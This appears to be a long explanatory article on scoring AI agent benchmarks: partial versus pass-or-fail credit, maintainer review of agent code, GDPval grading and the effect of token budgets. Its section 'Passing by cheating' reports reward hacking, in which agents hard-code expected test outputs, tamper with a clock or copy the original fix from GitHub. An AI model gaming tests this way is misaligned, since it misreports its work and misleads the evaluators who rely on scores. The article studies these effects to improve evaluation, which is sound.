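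After each run, the scorer compares the files, accounts and messages the agent left behind with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Ordinary code tests most checkpoints by looking for a particular value or file. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements, and these checkpoints account for 11.5% of the total score. A task is fully completed only if the agent satisfies every checkpoint.

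In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses for a conference and a talk. It needs account codes from a policy document, amounts from emailed receipts, matching charges from a bank account and an employee number from an earlier claim. One run took 493 steps and submitted a claim with five expense lines and three attachments. It scored 0.76 because some details of the daily allowances were wrong and a few images were missing from the attachments.

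Such results were typical. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, had an average partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and completed 13.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5, at 18.2%, but had a lower partial score of 48.9%. The gap between their partial scores is too small to establish which of the two makes more progress, but Opus 4.7 seems to have been better at turning similar progress into finished work.

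Full completion fell sharply with the time two annotators thought a person would need.

| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | Completed by GPT-5.5 | Completed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 minutes to 6 hours | 17 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's 24% represents six tasks out of 25, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the drop to zero is expected under an all-or-nothing rule when the work has many parts. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 27 checkpoints, it would satisfy all of them only 25% of the time. Real checkpoints are far from independent. With an independent 50% chance on each, an agent would almost never complete a task, yet GPT-5.5 averaged about 50% and completed 13%. Its successes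 must cluster on certain tasks, and neither average shows which ones.

### Measuring progress during a run

A final score, even a graded one, doesn't show when the agent made its progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the time limit to three hours and scored the work every 30 minutes. On the tasks carried over from the first version, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.53 after an hour. By the end, Astra had gained 0.03 and Sol 0.05. Checks during the run can also show when an agent overwrites correct work.

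One way to combine such measurements is to take the area under the score curve. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) defines an Anytime Index,

Σ ½(Qₜ + Qₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / [(b_T − b₁) Q_max]

where Qₜ is the best score the agent has reached by budget bₜ, b₁ and b_T are the smallest and largest budgets, and Q_max is the highest score any of the compared methods can reach. The numerator adds up the area between successive measurements, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

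Suppose two agents start at zero and evaluators score them every half hour for three hours. The first reaches 0.6 after half an hour and stays there. The second reaches 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and finally 0.9. With a Q_max of 0.9, the first agent's index is 0.61 and the second's is 0.42, even though the second has the better final result. An agent that improves early gets a higher index, which is useful if a user might stop the agent at any time but misleading if the user can wait the full three hours.

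*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports an experiment with automated search methods in which an area-based score and the final result favored different methods across the same eight runs. The proposed method had the better area-based score, but a simpler version overtook it after 1,216 of 2,000 rounds and stayed ahead.

The area also depends on the horizontal axis. If the budget runs from 1 million to 100 million tokens on an ordinary scale, 91% of the width lies above 10 million, so early progress has little effect on the area. On a logarithmic scale, the first tenfold increase in budget gets as much width as the second. If the axis measures time instead of tokens or steps, the area also depends on the model's speed. In Li and colleagues' three-hour runs, one step took 23 seconds with the fastest model and 141 seconds with the slowest.

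*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) points out that area measures in optimisation research also depend on how researchers rescale each problem's results. When nobody knows the best possible score, they often rescale against the best one observed so far, so a new record changes the older results. Taking the best score so far, as the Anytime Index does, also hides any later damage to the work. That is reasonable if the user can recover the best version, but an agent often cannot tell which version that was. It is therefore better to publish the curve along with its area.

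### Is half a task worth anything?

A high partial score can be badly misleading when one error or missing part makes the whole result unusable. For example, a claims office may reject an expense report with one wrong amount. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated business tasks made of many connected parts. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86% of the individual goals on average but completed none of the tasks. Across all models and settings, among runs that met at least 90% of their goals, the share that completed the whole task fell from 95% on the smallest tasks to 72% on the largest.

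This is a good reason not to read a partial score as the share of a job's value that an agent delivers. But an evaluator may want to know how close agents are to completing a kind of task, and pass-or-fail scores don't show this when every agent fails. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) recommends the graded score for research and the pass-or-fail score for deciding whether an agent is ready for use. No agent met the standard for acceptance on 45 of its 70 assignments, but the graded scores still showed which agent did best on each. Across all 70 assignments, Gemini scored highest on 38%, o3 on 35% and Claude on 27%.

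Li and colleagues expect near-misses to be an early sign that pass rates will rise. That seems plausible when agents fail because of small oversights, but less so when the last step needs an ability they lack. A checklist score alone also doesn't establish whether a person could easily finish the agent's work.

### Unequal points, easy points and mismatched scales

Points on a checklist rarely represent equal amounts of work. The best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting each step by the time a human would need, which would lower this run's score to about 43%. These weights are estimates, so evaluators should check whether other reasonable weights change the order of the agents.

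The first points on a graded scale can also be very easy to earn. When *Benchmark Factory* lowered a pass mark to 10 points out of 100, between 98% and 100% of the agents' code changes passed. An average score of 30 on such a scale could represent very little progress. On 30 of the new tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, agents averaged 0.65 with partial credit and 0.22 without it. Li and colleagues see the gap as useful progress that pass-or-fail scoring discards, but the size of the gap also depends on how much credit agents get for the early stages.

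Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting the scale at a trivial solution's score, as Dong and colleagues do with J₀ in their formula. The first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gave little weight to simple checks that the agent could see and most of the credit to harder, hidden cases. The OSWorld 2.0 team reviewed its checkpoints to make sure they represented meaningful progress.

Scales that differ between tasks can distort an average even more. On one ALE-Bench problem, the contest scores ranged over four orders of magnitude. When Dong and colleagues measured each result in proportion to the human reference, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total score. Using logarithms reduced that 79% to 11%. But logarithms cause a problem when the reference barely improves on the baseline. In a code optimisation benchmark, the expert had made one program only 1.001 times as fast. The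 formula divides by the logarithm of that speedup, which is close to zero, so without the cap at 3, this task would have made up a third of the total score. Dong and colleagues would exclude such tasks.

Evaluators who use graded scores have to judge what counts as no progress, what earns full marks and how much extra credit exceptional work deserves. Pass-or-fail scoring also requires someone to choose a pass mark, but it is easier to explain and leaves fewer choices to argue about.

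### When pass-or-fail scoring is the right choice

For some tasks, a graded score would add nothing useful. A password is either right or wrong, and a proof with a fatal gap doesn't establish its result. METR gives this as one reason to keep pass-or-fail scoring, since human effort may earn no credit until the work is finished. Its other reason is that pass-or-fail scoring requires less data about human performance. To convert a graded score into human effort, evaluators need to know what people achieve after many different amounts of work, while for a pass mark they need to know only how much work people take to reach it.

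Pass-or-fail scoring also fits decisions that depend on meeting a fixed standard. A company that wants to submit expense claims without checking them needs to know how often every field in a claim is correct. Even if 90% of fields are correct on average, every claim could contain an error. Evaluators should base the pass mark on the requirements of the job and set it before they see the results.

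On tasks with only two outcomes, the graded measure is the probability of success, p. Equal gains in p may differ greatly in value, since going from 95% to 100% can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. METR suggests −log₁₀(1 − p) as an alternative scale, which counts the nines in the success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 1, one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 2, and each further point means one-tenth as many failures.

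Evaluators who use a pass mark can still keep the underlying measurements. Krsteski and colleagues recommend publishing the result of each check alongside the final score. Anyone can then apply a stricter or more lenient standard to the same runs without paying for new ones.

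## Does passing an automatic check mean the work is usable?

Work that passes an automatic check has met the conditions written into that check, but usable work often has to meet others. The alternative is holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole result is usable. METR compared the two methods on software, and the automatic scores were much higher.

### How tests and reviewers come to disagree

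METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a task from stdlib-js, a large open-source code library. The agent has to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. The programmer who originally did the job also wrote 26 test cases. They check, for instance, that asking for the first three characters of "hello" returns "hel" and that an emoji with a skin tone stays whole. An agent could pass all 26 and still submit code that the project's maintainers would reject, because the tests don't check whether the documentation is adequate, whether the agent wrote its own tests, or whether other programmers could maintain the code.

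Tests can also fail good work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 issues (reported bugs and requested features) that programmers have already resolved in real open-source projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix. Epoch AI explains that the scorer then runs two sets of tests, one to check that the problem is solved and one to check that what worked before still works. The tests come from the original fix, and OpenAI warns that such tests can be too strict because programmers wrote them only to check one specific change. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed.

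Both errors affect the share of an agent's work that is usable, u:

u = p·v + (1 − p)·m

Here p is the share of runs that pass, v is the share of passing runs with usable work, and m is the share of failing runs with usable work. Anyone who treats the pass rate as the rate of usable work assumes that v is 1 and m is 0. If an agent passes 60% of its runs, and the work is usable in half of the passing runs and 4% of the failing ones, then u, the share of all runs with usable work, is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 32%.

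### METR's review of 15 code changes

METR's 2025 comparison used 18 issues, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, both mature open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The issues came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR wanted to understand this slowdown, given that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour.

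Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple scaffold, without seeing the tests. It passed all the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, and none was ready for the project to merge without further work.

| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
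| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests were more likely to have working core functionality. Other problems were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed, though there were too few cases to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole job.

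Four passing changes are far too few to estimate v. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, reviewers would still reject all four one time in 16. The reviewers also worked for METR, not the projects. These two projects have unusually strict standards, whereas a script that somebody needs only once can do without documentation.

### What maintainers would accept

METR (2026) therefore ran a larger study in which the reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. METR asked them to judge each change as they would in real life, but not to object if it lacked tests.

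The reviewers also judged 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so a large part of the disagreement must have been about finishing touches. But reviewers who reject about a third of previously merged human work will also reject some good work by agents.

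METR corrects for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if an agent passes the tests on 72% of issues and the maintainers accept its work on 34%, the corrected acceptance rate is 50%, and the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 38 percentage points to 22. In METR's results, the average gap was 35 points before the correction and 24 after it. Even with the correction, roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

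Dividing by 68% gives the right answer if maintainers reject good work equally often whoever wrote it and never accept bad work. If they accept some bad work, the agents' corrected rate is too high. Some maintainers may also have recognised old fixes from their own projects, which would make the 68% too high and the corrected rate too low.

Some of the rejected solutions did not resolve the issue or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others had only quality problems, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The share of acceptable solutions hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. All of that would appear in a benchmark score as progress in solving issues.

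Faulty tests mattered much less in this sample. Among the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, the maintainers found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Accounting for such cases barely changed the results.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this result is fragile. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

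The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after review. For this reason, METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions would probably remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 50% figure shouldn't be applied to the agents of late 2026. It is still good evidence that tests alone can overstate usefulness by a lot.

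### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. On cuda_backtesting, the task of speeding up a trading program, it might tamper with the clock. In several runs of METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code.

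Even moderate cheating can more than double an agent's apparent time horizon without making the agent any better at the work. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which has a true horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, cheats successfully in a quarter of the runs it would otherwise fail. Its pass rate is then 0.25 + 0.75p, where p is its honest success rate. This reaches 50% when p is one third. On METR's curve, that happens at tasks of about four and a half hours, which becomes the agent's apparent horizon.

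Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. Suppose an agent passes four of ten runs honestly, passes two by cheating and fails four.

| Treatment of the two cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 4 / 8 | 50% |
| Count them as failures | 4 / 10 | 40% |

METR left such runs out of its 2025 comparison. That is fair if the agent came across the answer by accident, since the run then doesn't show whether it could have done the job. But if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, leaving the runs out removes mostly failures and makes the agent look better than it is. Counting them as failures is stricter but can underrate an agent that might have succeeded without the shortcut. When the loophole lies in the task, evaluators can close it and run the agent again, which takes more work but avoids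 guessing.

METR's software flags suspicious runs using language models and a keyword search, but no rule for counting cheating runs helps when nobody detects the cheating. Holistic scoring can also miss cheating. A reviewer who reads the code would probably notice hard-coded answers, but a solution copied from the original developer would look excellent. Somebody has to read the record of what the agent did to catch the copying.

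### Comparing agents with professionals in GDPval

Much office work has no automatic tests. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work with that of other professionals. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Each is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

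The published results cover 220 of the tasks. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each model produced three versions per task, and three graders judged each version, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was judged at least as good as the expert's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models tested, with 47.6%. All seven are now more than a year old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

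If any comparisons end in ties, a model equal to the experts will have a combined rate of wins and ties above 50%. For example, if 10% of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, the model's rate would be 55%.

A win on *GDPval* also means only that one piece of work was better than another. Both may be unusable, or the model's work may lose and still be good enough. GDPval wins therefore measure something different from the decisions of METR's maintainers, who had to accept or reject each change by itself. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, credits a system with a GDPval task's full dollar value for a win or a tie and with nothing for a loss. It describes this rule as conservative about partial credit, but the rule is generous when the winning work would still need repairs before it could go to a client.

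The tasks are also more precisely specified than most real work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models all the context in the request, and found that the models did worse with less. Workers often have to work out what the client needs before they start.

### Expense, disagreement and polish

Human grading is slow. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour, so if graders made them one at a time, the 1,980 comparisons for a single model would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. An evaluator can rerun an automatic test on every new model at almost no cost, but people have to grade each new model's work.

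Graders also disagree with each other. In GDPval, two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and each grader independently found it with the same probability, that level of agreement would mean a grader is right about 82% of the time. An AI model whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. Real graders probably disagree most when the two pieces of work are close in quality, so a clearly better model should lose fewer comparisons to grader error. Adding graders averages out random disagreement, but not a preference they all share.

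Appearance is the obvious candidate for such a preference. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in GDPval and was particularly strong in formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly, including how the pages looked. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the preference for appearance is legitimate, because a client would also reject a report full of black squares. Across the models, when graders preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Appearance is more likely to mislead graders when an error is hard to see, since a grader with an hour may not find a wrong assumption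 in seven hours' worth of well-presented work.

Style can also reveal who did the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Language models can do the grading at much lower cost. OpenAI's experimental grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which matched the human verdict in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Three models agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases, which is weak evidence of accuracy because they may share the same biases.

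*WorkFactory* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of the GDPval benchmark graded by a language model. The results are converted to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model is instructed not to guess which system produced a piece of work or favour one because of its position. The two best systems in the study were rated 1612 and 1565, so the first should win about 57% of comparisons between them. A rating difference like this doesn't show whether either system matches a professional.

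Evaluators can save reviewers' time by testing every run automatically and having people review only a random sample. A sample of 100 passing runs is enough to estimate v to within about ten percentage points, and a smaller sample of failures would show whether the tests reject much good work. Evaluators can then correct the pass rate with the formula for u. They would need fresh samples for new models, because v may change as agents get better at documentation or at exploiting tests.

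### Work that only people can judge

In 2026 METR began to pay more attention to tasks that depend on judgement. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested the successor, Mythos 5.1, on a benchmark of conceptual reasoning and on an open-ended research task that ends in a written report.

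The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026 included two tasks of this sort. In one, agents designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In the other, METR compared models with people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

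The same article reports clear progress on designing evaluations. METR judged models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". If no design was useful, a model must be able to clear the bar without producing designs useful to METR's own researchers. A count of useful designs would then have missed the progress, because it would have been zero in both years.

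The raters in the design task were the kind of people who would use the result, so their verdict is more relevant than a checklist, but it also reflects what one organisation needs. Philosophical arguments are difficult to score for a different reason. No program can establish how good an argument is, so the reference scores have to come from people, and a model's score that differs from theirs could in principle reflect something they missed.

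Agents may do worse on such work because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a program can recognise success, as in coding and mathematics. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite, although people disagree about how to interpret the difference. METR had suggested in 2025 that the gap might close if language models became good enough judges to supply the reward for less easily checked work.

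Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a trend requires applying the same standard each year, and METR noted in its study of maintainers that reviewers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

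## How much does a score depend on the token budget?

Extra tokens can add more than ten percentage points to an agent's score on one benchmark and almost nothing on another. The most detailed evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

Their main experiment covers six of the models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro contain command-line and programming tasks, FrontierMath contains hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many subjects, and HealthBench contains conversations about health. Each model attempted each of the 398 tasks ten times, five with feedback on its submitted answers and five without, which makes almost 24,000 runs.

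The other two benchmarks test cybersecurity, and their results come from earlier work at AISI. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent exploits a weakness in a system to find hidden text. The second is The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

### How one set of long runs gives a whole curve

The researchers did not test each budget separately. They let every run continue up to a high limit and noted how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. If sᵢ is the best score in run i and κᵢ is that number of tokens, the curve for the run is

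Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's score curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 6 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 0.5 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million. An evaluator with a limit of 2 million tokens would report 40%.

The same method works for other limits. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of a set of hacking challenges on a budget of $2.10. When the researchers replayed the same runs with a cap of $0.80, the figure fell to 76.1%. Such replays assume the agent would have worked the same way if it had known about the lower limit.

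### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues looked up the budgets that other evaluators use and measured how much the score rose with larger ones. The last column below gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the ranges they tested differ so much between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
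|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench is more sensitive to the budget than its gain of 1.3 points suggests, because the budget rose by only 37%. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which presents the same research to a wider audience, reports gains of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks. It starts from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range for Terminal-Bench, whereas the table starts from the top of that range.

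The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The subset had only 12 problems, so each problem was worth 8.3 points, and the gain varied widely between models (±11 points). Some of these public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

Readers usually can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including research papers, companies' model reports and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit. Almost half did not state how many answers the model could submit.

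### Deciding whether a curve has levelled off

METR sets its token limit high enough for success to level off but does not specify how small the remaining gains must be. McFadyen and colleagues do. They compare the score y at the limit T with the score at half the limit:

g = [y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase. The curve is treated as having reached a plateau if g is below 1 percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

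With samples of this size, one or two runs can decide the test's result. FrontierMath has 60 runs per model and feedback condition, so a single run that first succeeds in the second half of its budget adds 1.7 points and gives a g of 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two late successes in 500 runs are enough to cross the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues use the test only to describe their curves, and it is too sensitive to chance to support much more.

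By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it got stuck early in the attack, and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of it.

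A plateau may also come from the set-up. In this study, a second language model ended a run if at least three successive submissions gave essentially the same answer. In runs without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where 34% of runs used up their tokens. It ended every such run on HealthBench, where a limit of 100 million tokens would have made no difference because the models had stopped producing new answers long before 10 million. Different instructions, better tools or a scaffold that made the model look for its own mistakes might have kept the curve rising. Limits on turns or time and poor summaries of the agent's earlier work can also flatten a curve.

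In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether models can break ciphers and other cryptographic algorithms, Claude Mythos 5 broke 119 scaled-down algorithm versions with two hours per task and 164 with sixteen. With the longer limit, it succeeded on 57 tasks it had failed before and failed on 12 it had solved. The researchers put the 12 reversals down to chance, since the model had only one attempt at each task. By the same reasoning, some of the 57 new successes must be luck. The researchers think the extra hours gave the model time to build and run its attacks, but no new skill in cryptanalysis. Even so, anyone who wants to know which algorithms are safe from the model needs the sixteen-hour result.

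### Repeated submissions and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score on all five main benchmarks. The table shows how much the success rate rose between the first submission and the last useful one. For HealthBench, they counted a reply as a success if it reached the median score of 0.38.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
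|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. Models took 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the total gain. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models could not guess through the options, but some of the remaining questions may still have only a few plausible answers. If so, part of the gain comes from elimination.

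On Terminal-Bench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions models needed. They got 90% of the gain within five submissions with feedback, but needed 14 without it.

Scores on HealthBench rose by about 14 points with repeated submissions but hardly at all with a larger token budget. Both can be true because the first three submissions produced 90% of the gain, and three replies to a health question can fit in a small budget.

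Whether an evaluation should include such feedback depends on the work. An agent writing code can run it, and an agent doing a hacking task can tell when it has found the hidden text. An agent answering a medical question normally has nobody to tell it how well its first reply scored.

### Counting the best, first or last answer

The curves credit a run with its best submission. Suppose an agent that gets no feedback submits a wrong answer, then a right one, then another wrong one. The run counts as a success, even though a user who took the first or last answer would have got a wrong one.

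When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission instead of the best, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good reply and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, so the last answer was as good as the best. The last submission is the more realistic one to count for agents that people will use without a checker. A small pilot suggests that a language model can recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

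### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or split them across ten independent runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
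| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

If each short run had an independent chance q of solving a task, at least one of ten runs would solve it with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 65% when q is 10%. But the runs are far from independent, since an agent tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Each run must also be long enough to finish the work, which is why splitting the budget helps only at large budgets on the programming and mathematics benchmarks.

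Ten short runs help most on the two benchmarks where good answers are hardest to recognise. The 78% on HealthBench is reached only if someone always picks the best of the ten answers. Reliable tests make this realistic on a programming task, but the gain there is small.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. These models seem to correct themselves within a long run, so starting again helps them less.

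### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A new model can outscore an old one at the same budget because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solves them more often. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. A task is within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it. For tasks within reach, efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

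| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Output tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

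Reach partly depends on reliability. In five runs, a task that a model solves 10% of the time has an 8% chance of counting as within reach, while one that it solves 50% of the time has an 81% chance. Some of the gain in reach may therefore come from better reliability on tasks that older models solved occasionally.

The efficiency figures could also understate progress, because newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every model could solve, the token saving grew slightly on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro but shrank to about 60% on the capture-the-flag tasks.

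If newer models improve mainly on hard tasks, and hard tasks need many tokens, a low token limit will hide part of the improvement. Suppose an old model scores 20% with 1 million tokens and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, while a new one scores 30% and gains 25 points. The gap between them is 10 points at 1 million tokens and 40 points at 100 million.

On some benchmarks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in the token budget. The Kendall correlation between this gain and the models' release dates was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. It was weak on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also start to succeed at smaller budgets, so a low limit still captures some of their progress.

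AISI noticed the change in its cybersecurity tests in late 2025. Until then, most models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported in March 2026 that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, and about 8% of the tasks took agents between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. On its simulated network attacks, AISI measured gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

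### What the limit does to a time horizon

A token limit cuts off long tasks first. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent used in a successful run, and compared that number with the time the task takes a person. Token use rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. AISI now thinks the attack in The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, up from its earlier estimate of 14, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

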